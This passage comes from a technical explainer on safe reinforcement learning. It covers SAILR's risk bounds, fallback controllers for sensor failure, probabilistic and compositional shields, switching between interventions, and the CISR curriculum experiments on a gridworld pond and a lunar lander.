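Summing these discounted increases over all steps gives the fraction in the theorem. The increases accumulate as before, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the number of steps.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem multiplies the total slack $\sigma + \eta$ by 100. A slack of 0.0001 therefore adds 0.01 to the limit on risk, while a slack of 0.01 adds 1, which makes the limit useless because a probability can never exceed 1. An intermediate line of the proof gives a tighter limit, because extra risk can build up only while the learner has not yet failed. The table assumes that the backup's estimated risk at the start is zero.

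| Total slack $\sigma + \eta$ | Limit from Theorem 2 | Limit from the tighter line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 (empty) | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 8 (empty) | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 20 (empty) | 0.95 |

A slack of 0.0001 is very hard to achieve with a trained network. Wagener and colleagues show that an error of up to $\delta$ in the estimates can add $(1+\gamma)\delta$ to $\sigma$. Even with $\eta = 0$, the network would have to be accurate to about 0.00005 for every action in every safe state. Planning ahead with an exact model helps, since each step of look-ahead multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes about 460 steps to reduce $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001.

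The theorem depends on the backup's risk only at the starting states. The guarantee holds even if the backup is useless elsewhere, because the rule stops the learner from raising the estimated risk by much on average. For example, if the backup's risk at the start is 1% and there is no slack, the learner may still enter a region where the backup fails half the time, but the chance that it is there at any given step is at most 2%, ignoring the discount.

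The stricter conditions for a guarantee without exceptions require the reset or backup to succeed from every state in which it may have to take over. They are a special case of SAILR's conditions. If $\sigma$, $\eta$ and the estimated risk at the start are all zero, the inequality above keeps the estimate at zero for the whole episode, so the learner never leaves the recoverable states. SAILR requires less of the backup, but its risk estimate must be nearly right even in states where the backup is bad.

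### What SAILR did in simulation

In 2021 Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One was rewarded for driving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. Its backup braked to a halt. The other, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, was rewarded for speed but had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. Its main backup planned 16 steps ahead. On both tasks, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods that only constrain the expected number of violations.

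The theorem doesn't explain all of this success. The experiments used $\eta = 0.08$ when neural networks estimated the driving robot's risk, and $\eta = 0.2$ for the runner with the planning backup. At a discount of 0.99, both values make the theorem's limit too loose to rule anything out. The limit can be meaningful only for the driving robots whose mechanism simulated the braking, where $\eta = 0$.

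The results depended heavily on a safety margin in the risk estimate, which counted closeness to the boundary as risk, starting half a unit away for the driving robot. When the researchers removed this margin, only the version with an exact simulator still combined safe training with high reward. Another version used a simulator that assumed half the robot's true mass, which made the brakes look twice as strong as they were. It accumulated far more violations during training without the margin than with it.

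In later work, *ProSh* (2025) gives a guarantee during training that depends only on how accurately a learned function predicts the backup's risk, but its theory covers only deterministic environments. The paper suggests a margin that adapts to the function's accuracy, since the estimates are worst early in training.

### When a sensor fails

A backup controller that works perfectly in theory may need information that is no longer available. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, using a neural network trained on clear mornings to estimate its position from camera images. Rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. A backup controller that relied on the same estimates would also have steered the aircraft off the runway.

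Their remedy is a fallback that uses only measurements that are still trustworthy, such as those from a motion sensor. They look for a *recovery set* $\mathcal{X}_R$ in which this limited information is enough to stay safe:

$$f\big(s, \pi_R(y), w\big) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{X}_R \text{ and every disturbance } w.$$

Here $y$ is the trustworthy measurement and $\pi_R$ is the recovery policy. A delivery drone that has landed in a field is in a recovery set, because it needs no obstacle detector to stay there. Reaching the set is harder, since a drone that drops when its camera fails may land in a tree or on a road. So while the camera works, the controller keeps a plan ready for reaching the recovery set without the camera, and changes the drone's normal route only as much as needed to keep such a plan available.

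In the pond example, the position sensor might fail permanently. If its last reading was in row 2 or 3, the mechanism can keep steering the learner north indefinitely, because the learner then only slides along those rows. It can likewise keep steering west from A1 or B1, and east from D1 or E1. Every square except the hole has a direction that stays safe without further readings, but no single direction is safe from all of these squares, so the last reading must be correct. If the sensor has already gone wrong and shows B2 when the learner is on B1, the mechanism steers north, and the learner slides into the hole with probability 0.1.

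So the mechanism must also detect the failure in time. Sinha and colleagues use a detector that scores how unusual each image is, and they set its alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to trial runs in the new conditions. The technique works with any detector, though a poor one causes more false alarms. The method guarantees that the system stays safe throughout a run of limited length with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the taxiing simulator, it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the network's original training.

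The designer must choose how much camera error to tolerate before the fallback starts. A large tolerance forces the vehicle to keep wider distances in normal operation, while a small one triggers the fallback more often. The guarantee also holds only if the remaining measurements stay accurate. If the sensors that provide them share a power supply with the camera, one fault can disable them all.

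### Probabilistic shields

Shields can also be designed to allow some risk. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the usual rule, which allows an action if the best chance of staying safe for the $k$ steps after it is at least $\lambda$ (lambda) times the best chance available in that state. On C2, heading north gives the best chance, which is 1, and heading east gives 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.85$, the shield allows the move east.

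The rule looks only a limited number of steps ahead because, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues explain in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often one whatever the learner does. Their shield for a two-player version of Snake looked 15 steps ahead and computed the risks while the snake was moving to its next junction. The shielded learner never lost through a collision and won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an unshielded one. In an extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they warn that a limited look-ahead can lead the learner into a situation where every action is risky.

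Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the risk of the whole episode. A learner that returns to C2 and heads east five times in one episode falls in with probability 41%, even though the shield allowed every move. Heck and colleagues found in 2026 that standard probabilistic shields guarantee no limit at all. In one of their tests, a program managed a battery-powered device under a risk limit of 0.01. A common type of shield let every action through, and the risk stayed at 0.479.

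They also proved that better design cannot always avoid this. If the tolerated risk is zero, a shield can be both safe and *maximally permissive*, meaning it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. For any tolerated risk strictly between zero and one, there are environments where no shield can be both. Suppose a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability, each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors crashes half the time, which is within the limit. A policy that takes the shortcut in whichever corridor the robot enters always crashes. When the robot reaches the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it is unsafe, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with the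 safe policy that takes only that shortcut.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by requiring the learner to commit itself in advance. The state includes a remaining risk allowance $q$. Along with each action, the learner divides the allowance among the possible next states, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q(s) \quad \text{and} \quad q(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

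where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from $s'$. In the corridor example, the learner can assign its whole allowance to the left corridor and none to the right. On C2 of the pond, a learner with an allowance of 0.12 may head east. The hole uses up 0.1 of it, which leaves about 0.022 on whichever other square the learner reaches, so it can't make the same move from C2 again in that episode.

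The method limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, during and after training, as long as the shield stays in place. It requires a finite problem with known safety-relevant probabilities. Two papers reduce the need for such a model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities during training and updates the shield and the policy together. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict whether a manoeuvre of several steps will end safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps did, with equal task performance.

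### Guarantees from smooth dynamics

A learner without a model can still draw conclusions about untried actions if small changes in its actions have only small effects. Suppose a drone stays safe with probability 0.99 at one throttle setting, and this probability can change by at most 0.5 per unit of throttle. The probability is at least 0.94 at any setting within 0.1 units of the first. The learner can try those settings and work outward from there.

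The 2025 method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues uses a more general version of this argument, and its safety theorem covers every setting the learner tries. The 2026 recovery-based shield with Gaussian process models relies on a similar idea, since these models also predict the effects of untried actions from the effects of similar ones.

The safety level in the 2025 theorem is the probability of being safe at the worst single instant, which is a weaker guarantee than the same probability of staying safe throughout. For example, if a different tenth of all runs is outside the safe region during each second of a ten-second period, 90% of the runs are safe at every instant, yet every run is unsafe at some point.

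The proof also requires a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, the number of settings to try grows at most with the cube of the desired precision, and the number of runs per setting grows at most with the cube of the number of settings. Making the estimates twice as precise can therefore multiply the total number of runs by about 4,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Strict risk limits also reduce how much the learner finds out. In the paper's two-dimensional simulation, the mean squared error of the predicted safety levels was 0.70 with an accepted risk of 0.1, and 0.002 with no limit on risk. The learner with the limit had seen only a small part of the possible settings.

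Smoothness is a natural assumption for a drone in gusty air but not near a wall, where a small change in course can turn a near miss into a crash. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave sudden changes, such as those in encounters between cars and pedestrians, to future work.

### Is a small probability good enough for a catastrophe?

Researchers disagree about whether to accept any probability of an irreversible failure. The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier functions recommends hard limits in such cases. But Heck and colleagues note that absolute safety is unattainable in many settings, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that unconditional guarantees are often too conservative.

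A shield that allows no risk can block most of a learner's choices. One of the environments that Heck and colleagues tested is a slippery grid of fifteen squares with a pit, much like the small pond. A zero-risk shield allowed only 2% of the choices of a learner that ignored safety. With a risk limit of 0.2, one of their new shields allowed about 94%, at an actual risk of 0.125. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a simulated robot, but a one in eight chance of a crash is unacceptable for a vehicle with passengers. In that case, the 2% figure is a reason to redesign the task or the vehicle.

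Defenders of probability limits can also point out that an exception-free proof doesn't make the real risk zero, because its assumptions may be false:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{assumptions false}) + \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{assumptions true}).$$

A strict proof removes only the last term. If the designer is 99% sure of the assumptions, up to 1% of risk remains.

But the two kinds of risk accumulate differently. As long as the environment doesn't change, a trigger set that is right in one episode is right in all of them, so a 1% chance that it is wrong is still 1% after ten thousand episodes. A separate 1% risk in each episode makes a violation practically certain over the same period. This difference favours the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because the chance that their estimated ranges are wrong counts once for the whole of training, although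 any risk the shield permits per episode still adds up.

A limit on the probability of catastrophic failure is meaningful only if it covers all episodes on all machines together. If ten thousand robots train for a thousand episodes each, keeping the chance of even one catastrophe below 1% requires a risk of about one in a billion per episode. Confirming that risk by testing alone would take three billion episodes without a failure. The figure would have to come largely from engineering knowledge of the machine and its backup, which a guarantee without exceptions also requires.

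## When a single fixed intervention is enough for safety

If one intervention meets the conditions of Proposition 2 for every unsafe state, the designer can keep it unchanged for the whole of training. Whatever the learner does,

$$\Pr(s_t \in D \text{ at some step } t \text{ of some training episode}) = 0,$$

provided that every episode starts outside $D$ and that the environment and the list of unsafe states stay the same. Turchetta and colleagues accordingly call a commitment to any one of their interventions "sufficient for safety".

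A designer with several such interventions can therefore choose the one under which the learner learns best. In the 2020 experiments on the ten-by-ten pond, all three interventions were equally safe during training, but success rates in later tests ranged from 0% under the hard reset to 85% under one of the soft resets. If the conditions hold only approximately, the choice affects safety too. On the lunar lander, learners had more failures under the wide funnel than under the narrow one. Those that switched from the narrow funnel to the wide one fell in between, averaging 1.7 failures each.

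The guarantee covers only the steps the learner takes under the intervention. If a designer periodically switches the intervention off to measure progress, the learner can fall into the hole during each test. CISR's design includes a special intervention that stays on during such tests, but Turchetta and colleagues measured each learner's final performance without it in their experiments.

The intervention must also cover every unsafe state. Training wheels keep a bicycle upright but don't stop a child from riding into a wall, so they are enough by themselves only if falling over is the sole danger.

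### Two holes

Suppose the small pond has a second hole at C3, so that $D = \{\text{C1}, \text{C3}\}$. Intervention 1 guards C1 with the trigger set {C1, B1, C2, D1}, and intervention 2 guards C3 with {C3, B3, C2, D3}. Neither is safe alone, because a learner on B3 can walk east into C3 under intervention 1, and a learner on B1 can walk east into C1 under intervention 2.

The trigger sets are easy to combine. Let $D_k$ be a trigger set that satisfies containment and no one-step entry for hazard $k$. A state outside the union

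$$D_\cup = D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_K$$

is outside each $D_k$, so no action there can lead into any of the hazards. The union therefore satisfies containment and no one-step entry for all hazards at once.

The resets need a new check, because each was only required to land outside its own trigger set. They must now land outside the union. Suppose intervention 1 lifts the learner north, away from C1, and intervention 2 lifts it south, away from C3. Two things can go wrong:

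- From C2, intervention 1 lifts the learner one square north and drops it into the hole at C3, which is outside intervention 1's trigger set.
- From B1, intervention 1 lifts the learner two squares north to B3, and intervention 2 lifts it back to B1. This continues until the episode ends. The learner never falls in, but it never gets control back either.

Returning the learner to A1 from all seven trigger squares avoids both problems. A reset may also end on another trigger square, as long as that square isn't a hole and the chain of resets eventually leads out of the union. On C2, where both interventions apply, the designer has to decide which reset to use. (With every reset leading to A1, the learner can't reach the goal. But this pond has no safe crossing anyway, since each step east from C2 carries a 20% risk of a fall.)

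### When escaping one hazard leads into another

If the mechanism has only ordinary moves, it must go north from C2 to be certain of avoiding the hole at C1, and south to be certain of avoiding the hole at C3. So C2 is recoverable for each hole alone but not for both together.

The same can happen to the car. Suppose it is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and a lorry is following 4 m behind at the same speed. The lorry starts braking half a second after the car does, at 4 m/s². The car can stop within 10 m, so it can avoid the wall. But the lorry travels 5 m before it brakes and 12.5 m while braking, so it would stop 13.5 m past where the car's rear bumper is now. The car would have to take at least 13.5 m to stop to avoid being hit, and it has only 12 m. At this speed, braking avoids both dangers only if the car has at least 10 m ahead of it and the distances ahead and behind add up to at least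 17.5 m. A mechanism that checks the two distances separately can miss the second condition.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints *compatible* in a state if a single command satisfies all of them. They point out that most results on control barrier functions cover only one constraint. Their own result covers upper and lower limits on several quantities that the machine can control independently. In the simplest case, a robot sets its speed $\dot y$ directly and has to keep its position $y$ between $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$. The two constraints are

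$$-\alpha\,(y - y_{\min}) \;\le\; \dot y \;\le\; \alpha\,(y_{\max} - y),$$

where $\alpha > 0$ sets how fast the robot may approach a limit. The right-hand side always exceeds the left-hand side by $\alpha(y_{\max} - y_{\min})$, so some speed satisfies both. The result assumes fixed limits and ignores how strong the motors are. In the example with the lorry, the rear limit moves forward until it leaves no room in front of the wall.

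When hazards can conflict, the designer has to look for dead ends. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, start with one shield per hazard and keep only the actions that all the shields allow. They then remove every state that has no allowed action left, and every action that might lead to such a state, and repeat this until nothing changes. On the pond with two holes, the procedure gives:

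| Square | Allowed by the shield for C1 | Allowed by the shield for C3 | Allowed by both | After removing dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | west | any | west | west |
| B2 | any | any | any | west |
| B3 | any | west | west | west |
| C2 | north | south | none | removed |

B2 borders neither hole, but the learner may only go west from there because any other move could take it to C2. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) rules out such conflicts by combining shields only if they share at least one allowed action in every state.

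### Several backups for the same hazard

A mechanism needs only one working backup that avoids all the hazards, so a designer with several backup controllers for the same hazards can take the union of their recoverable sets. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeSpace* that a union of controlled-invariant sets is itself controlled-invariant. Any state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and that set's controller can keep the system in that set.

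In one simulation, a satellite with weak thrusters had to keep its heat shield within a certain angle of a fixed direction. Each of five backup controllers turned the satellite toward a different safe orientation. The satellite could follow a commanded path along the edge of the permitted region when the filter had all five controllers, but the filter kept it away from the edge when it had only one.

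A mechanism that switches to whichever backup works needs no further condition. Ong and colleagues wanted a filter whose commands change smoothly, so they also require compatibility, which means that where recoverable sets overlap, one command must satisfy the constraints of every overlapping set.

SAILR has a corresponding rule for mechanisms that estimate risk. Suppose there are $K$ of them, all with the same threshold $\eta$. Mechanism $k$ has a backup $\mu_k$, a risk estimate $\bar Q_k$, and a slack $\sigma_k$, which limits how optimistic the estimate can be. Wagener and colleagues combine them by taking the lowest estimate for each action:

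$$\bar Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_k \bar Q_k(s,a).$$

The new backup, $\mu_{\min}$, always chooses the action with the lowest $\bar Q_{\min}$. The combined mechanism is admissible with slack $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest of the $K$ slacks. To see why, take any safe state $s$ and action $a$, and let $k$ be the mechanism with the lowest estimate for them. Then

$$\bar Q_{\min}(s,a) + \sigma_{\max} \;\ge\; \bar Q_k(s,a) + \sigma_k \;\ge\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q_k(s',\mu_k)\big] \;\ge\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q_{\min}(s',\mu_{\min})\big].$$

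The middle step is the admissibility of mechanism $k$, and the last holds because $\mu_{\min}$ picks the lowest estimate available in $s'$.

When the car is too close to the wall to stop, a SAILR mechanism whose only backup is braking no longer intervenes. If the designer adds a backup that can swerve around the wall, the combined mechanism blocks actions that would make swerving impossible, and it can perform the swerve itself.

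The estimated risk at the start is never higher for the combination than for any single mechanism, but the combination has the largest slack of any mechanism in it. If the slack is 0.0001 for braking and 0.001 for swerving, a car that can do both has more ways to escape, but the proof allows ten times as much additional risk as for braking alone (with $\eta = 0$).

The rule also requires all the estimates to cover the same unsafe states. In the pond with two holes, an estimate that covers only C1 gives heading north from C2 a risk of zero. The minimum is then also zero, although the move leads into C3 with probability 0.8. If the estimates cover different hazards, the designer can add them instead, as long as they all assume the same backup, because the chance of hitting at least one hazard is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

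### Switching during training

A teacher may want to change interventions, usually to help the learner progress. If resets take one step and each intervention is safe by itself for all of $D$, the teacher can switch at any time and for any reason. The proof of Proposition 2 uses only the intervention active at each step, so earlier ones don't matter. This is why Turchetta and colleagues can let their teacher experiment with sequences of interventions.

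A reset that relies on memory can still get stuck. Suppose a learner steps from two squares away from a hole to a square next to the hole, just as the teacher switches from the soft reset with a range of one square to the one with a range of two. The new reset returns the learner to its previous square, which now also triggers a reset, so the mechanism sends it back to the square next to the hole, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The learner is safe but can't act during that time. The teacher can avoid this by switching only between episodes.

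If resets take several steps, switching between interventions can cause a crash. For example, suppose the car has two possible interventions, one that brakes at 5 m/s² and one that brakes at 4 m/s². Each is safe if used from the start. Under the stronger one, the learner may drive at 10 m/s when it is 12 m from the wall, because the intervention takes over only at 11.41 m. If the teacher then switches to the weaker one, it takes over immediately, but the car needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the wall at 2 m/s.

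The repair is to check the present state before switching. Let $\mathcal{R}_j$ be the set of states that are recoverable for the backup controller of intervention $j$. The teacher may switch to $j$ at time $t$ only if

$$s_t \in \mathcal{R}_j.$$

From then on, the proof for intervention $j$ applies as if the episode had started in $s_t$. Switching from weaker to stronger brakes is always allowed, because any state that is recoverable with the weaker brakes is also recoverable with the stronger ones. To switch from stronger to weaker brakes, the teacher may have to leave the old intervention in place until the condition holds, or have the old backup controller stop the car first, since a parked car is recoverable with either set of brakes.

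Switching controllers may also take time. *Multi-Agent Transportation of Free-Flyers in Microgravity Via Pushing Interaction Under Human-in-the-Loop Control* (2026) describes robots that have to relocate before their main controller can resume. The main controller may take over only in states from which the system is certain to stay in the safe set for as long as relocating takes. If the switch in the car example takes 0.1 seconds and the learner can accelerate in the meantime, the car needs 14.02 m instead of 12.5 m to stop with the weaker brakes.

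Checking the state at every switch keeps the car from hitting the wall, but frequent switching can still make it oscillate, even if each controller would keep it steady on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the trusted controller in charge for a minimum time before the other one may return.

### When the hazards change

An intervention can stop being sufficient when the environment changes. If the hole at C3 opens halfway through training, intervention 1 no longer meets the conditions, even if no learner has fallen in yet. If the hole at C1 freezes over instead, intervention 1 remains safe but is needlessly strict. The designer may never find out, because the intervention keeps the learner away from C1. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which updates its shield with new data, has the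 same problem. The learner has to explore partly beyond what the current shield allows, which reduces safety somewhat but provides information.

Anand and colleagues see such changes as a reason to add shields after training. If a learner trains under a shield, any change to the system or its requirements means recomputing the shielded policy. If the shield is added after training, recomputing it alone is often enough.

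Even that can take too long for a moving robot. Corsi and colleagues considered a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. Their coarsest map had 400 cells, each of which might be blocked, so covering every combination would take $2^{400}$ shields, too many to compute. They instead computed one shield per cell in advance, which took 3 to 19 minutes on a personal computer, and combined the relevant ones during the drive with the procedure described above. In simulated navigation tasks, this was up to five times faster than computing each new shield from scratch.

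Shield updates still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the simulated robot chose an action every 0.1 seconds. A physical robot would need faster updates or would have to rely on its old shield for many steps.

The old shield can do this job because, in Corsi and colleagues' method, each shield keeps the robot inside territory it has already seen. The robot sees only a square area around itself, and the shield treats everything beyond it as unsafe. When the view changes, the new shield may have no safe action for the robot's current state. The old shield then stays in force until the new one covers the robot's state, which is the same condition as for switching brakes. The proof requires all obstacles to stand still, so the guarantee no longer holds if a person walks into the area the robot has already checked. The simulated robots also got stuck at times,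 a known problem with shields.

Changes in how the robot itself behaves are harder to handle because it can't see them as it sees an obstacle. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers the hidden change from the robot's recent behaviour and blocks actions whose predicted outcome is too uncertain. This reduced violations in simulation, but the theory limits only the average rate of safety costs, and that limit depends on how accurate the predictions are.

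*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing shields treat their model of the environment as fixed and correct, and presents a method that repairs the shield's logical rules when the environment changes. In tests on a simulated mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, learners with these adaptive shields followed the rules and earned nearly the best possible reward.

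## What a fixed intervention costs in performance

Two interventions can protect a learner equally well during training and still leave it with very different skills. In 2020 Turchetta and colleagues compared six ways of training on their ten-by-ten pond. Each learner trained for 11 stages of 10,000 steps, then crossed the pond alone for another 10,000 steps. Some learners had the same intervention throughout, some followed a sequence of interventions that CISR's teacher had optimised, and some had no protection. Others followed an older teaching method by Matiisen and colleagues, which has to learn from scratch which intervention helps each learner.

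| Training | Success when tested alone | Average return | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reset only | 0% | −0.22 | 0 |
| Soft reset only, within one square of a hole | 85.0% | 4.84 | 0 |
| Soft reset only, within two squares | 82.7% | 4.67 | 0 |
| Older teaching method | 57.4% | 3.08 | 0 |
| Optimised sequence | 96.0% | 5.37 | 0 |
| No intervention | 76.8% | 4.33 | about 3,076 |

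The figures are averages over groups of ten learners, and the whole experiment ran with three random seeds. The two soft resets differ by less than the spread between seeds, but the optimised sequence leads by much more than that.

Both soft resets produced better learners than unprotected training did in the same number of steps. An unprotected learner fell in about once every 36 steps on average, and each fall ended the episode, so it spent much of its training near the start. The fixed interventions still did worse than the optimised sequence. Performance was 11 percentage points lower with the better soft reset and fell to zero with the hard reset.

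### Why each reset stalls

Under the hard reset, learners never found the goal because each rescue erased their progress. A learner also gets no reward to guide it until it reaches the goal, so its moves don't improve.

Under a soft reset, learners found the goal early, but their success rate then levelled off. Turchetta and colleagues attribute this to the reset's leniency, which lets a learner recover from mistakes in a way the real pond does not. A protected learner that slips onto a trigger square loses only a step or two, or one or two hundredths of a point. Without the reset, its next move may end the episode and lose it the 6 points for reaching the goal. The budget on rescues is meant to discourage such slips, but it is looser under the soft resets than under the hard one.

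The optimised sequence started with a soft reset and later switched to the hard one. By then the learner knew how to reach the goal, so the hard reset no longer hindered it. In the earlier example of a goal 20 moves away, a learner that has raised its chance of a good move from 0.8 to 0.98 needs about 25 steps under the hard reset instead of 510. From then on, the hard reset is useful because it gives mistakes serious consequences, as they will have when the learner acts without intervention.

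### The lander

In the landing task, the narrow and wide funnels did not fully meet the conditions of Proposition 2, so even protected learners sometimes failed in training. Turchetta and colleagues optimised a sequence for learners with exact sensors and a neural network with two hidden layers. They then reused it, without further tuning, for learners with noisy position sensors and for learners with only one hidden layer. The table gives the success rate of the finished learners in the original environment, with the average number of training failures per learner in brackets.

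| Training | Standard learner | Noisy sensors | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel only | 72.7% (0.9) | 63.2% (1.8) | 81.7% (1.3) |
| Wide funnel only | 79.2% (3.5) | 78.8% (4.2) | 72.2% (3.5) |
| Optimised sequence | 89.2% (1.7) | 83.4% (2.6) | 92.1% (1.9) |
| No intervention | 88.5% (1,251) | 86.0% (1,696) | 94.5% (1,175) |

The optimised sequence began with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one. It beat both fixed funnels for every kind of learner. Compared with no intervention, its success rate was about the same for the standard learner and slightly lower for the other two, with several hundred times fewer training failures.

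Turchetta and colleagues explain that the narrow funnel makes exploration easier but keeps the learner from seeing large parts of the environment, so it learns quickly but stops improving early. The wide funnel is closer to the original environment but makes exploration harder, so learning is slow. One of the paper's reviewers found this puzzling, since the wide funnel leaves more room to explore. The slower learning is probably due to how rarely the craft lands. The narrow funnel leaves it little choice but to come down over the pad, where it soon lands and receives the 100 points for landing. Under the wide funnel, it can drift off to the side, where the intervention lifts it whenever it gets too low, and reach the 500-step limit without ever landing.

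Which fixed funnel is better also depends on the learner. The wide funnel did better for the standard learner and the learner with noisy sensors, but the narrow funnel did better for the learner with a single hidden layer. A designer who picks a fixed intervention by testing it on one kind of learner may pick the wrong one for another.

### How the teacher chooses the sequence

CISR's teacher follows a simple rule. At the end of each stage, it tests the learner under the current intervention and estimates two quantities: the average return, and how far the average number of trigger-state entries exceeds the budget $\tau_i$. It moves on to the next intervention in its sequence when

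$$\text{return} \ge \omega_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{excess entries} \le \omega_2.$$

The learner moves to the next intervention when it does the task well enough and needs little enough help. A sequence with at most $K$ switches has $K+1$ interventions and a pair of thresholds for each switch, so $3K+1$ numbers describe it. Turchetta and colleagues allowed two switches in the pond task, which requires seven numbers, and one in the landing task, which requires four.

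The teacher's aim is to find the numbers that produce the best finished learner. It can't calculate this in advance. It has to train a learner from beginning to end under one setting, see how well that learner does, and try another setting on a new learner. Because each trial is expensive, the teacher uses *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of methods for finding the best setting in few trials. From the results so far, a statistical model predicts the score $\mu(x)$ of each untried setting $x$, along with the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that prediction. The next setting to try is the one that maximises

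$$\mu(x) + c\,\sigma(x),$$

where $c$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The teacher therefore tries settings that look good and settings about which it knows little.

On the pond, Turchetta and colleagues tried ten random settings and then 20 that the method proposed, training one learner for each. This took 30 learners and 3.3 million training steps before the first learner could benefit from the finished sequence. In the landing task, results varied so much between learners that the team trained ten for each of 14 settings, a total of 140 learners and 210 million steps.

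Turchetta and colleagues also left the finished learners unprotected during scoring. Because training was over by then, they did not use CISR's special intervention for tests, which tends to make scores too low. Such unprotected tests can cause far more failures than training. In the final comparison on the landing task, each learner flew without protection for 200,000 steps. At roughly 200 steps per landing and a failure rate of about one in ten, that is around 100 failures per learner, compared with fewer than two during training under the optimised sequence.

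The training needed to optimise the teacher's sequence of interventions matters little in a simulator, but with physical robots it could exceed the training that the sequence saves. Turchetta and colleagues suggest optimising the sequence in simulation and then applying it to physical robots, or optimising it on robots with one set of sensors and reusing it on robots with another. The results for noisy sensors and smaller networks support the second idea, at least when the differences between learners are modest.

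### Would a simple rule do as well?

The NeurIPS reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues' paper liked the framework more than the evidence for it. One pointed out that the results left out the first 30 to 100 learners, which were used to train the teacher. Another asked whether giving the first few learners a worse experience than later ones might be an ethical problem in real life. A third thought that sequences with so few parameters were too simple to support the paper's broad claims.

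The strongest doubt came from the first reviewer, who suspected that a simple heuristic might do very well when the teacher switches only once or twice. The reviewer said the paper should at least compare its teacher with one that switches at regular intervals.

Counting the possibilities makes this doubt look reasonable. In the landing task, there were two funnels, 15 stages and at most one switch. Only 30 different schedules fit that description, so with 140 learners Turchetta and colleagues could have tried every one of them at least four times. On the pond, three interventions could fill 11 stages in about 177,000 ways, but the limit of two switches leaves 603. (The teacher's thresholds do have one advantage over any schedule, since they let a slow learner stay longer in a stage.)

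Turchetta and colleagues replied by adding the comparison with the older teaching method, pointing to the number of possible sequences, and showing that the teacher improved from one learner to the next. The reviewer welcomed the comparison but was only partly persuaded. A teacher can improve even on an easy problem if a large share of the possible sequences work well, and the reply did not rule that out. The reviewer who had found the sequences too simple still wanted a test with more interventions to choose from.

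Sextro and Loos later ran a version of the missing test in *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*. They compared the trained teacher with two rules that ignore the learner's progress. One always uses the multi-step reset described earlier. The other starts with short resets and lengthens them as training goes on. The version of this second rule that worked best on the original pond lengthened the reset by one step every four stages. None of the protected learners fell in during training.

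| Training | Success, original pond | Success, larger map |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reset of several steps (six; eight on the larger map) | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Reset that lengthens during training | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Trained teacher | 74.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed reset of one step | 82.0% | 59.7% |
| Older teaching method | 65.9% | 39.8% |
| No intervention | 64.1% | 74.1% |

On both maps, the best result came from a single fixed intervention, a reset of six steps. It makes a mistake matter without wiping out all progress, so it combines much of what the soft and hard resets do separately. The trained teacher fell well short of the 96.0% in the original paper, and on the original pond it did worse than the plain one-step reset. Sextro and Loos also had to tune their reset. If they tried each of nine reset lengths on ten learners, that took 90 learners, three times the teacher's 30, though they were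 tuning one number instead of seven. The result suggests that much of the performance lost in the 2020 experiments was due to which resets were available, and less to keeping one of them throughout.

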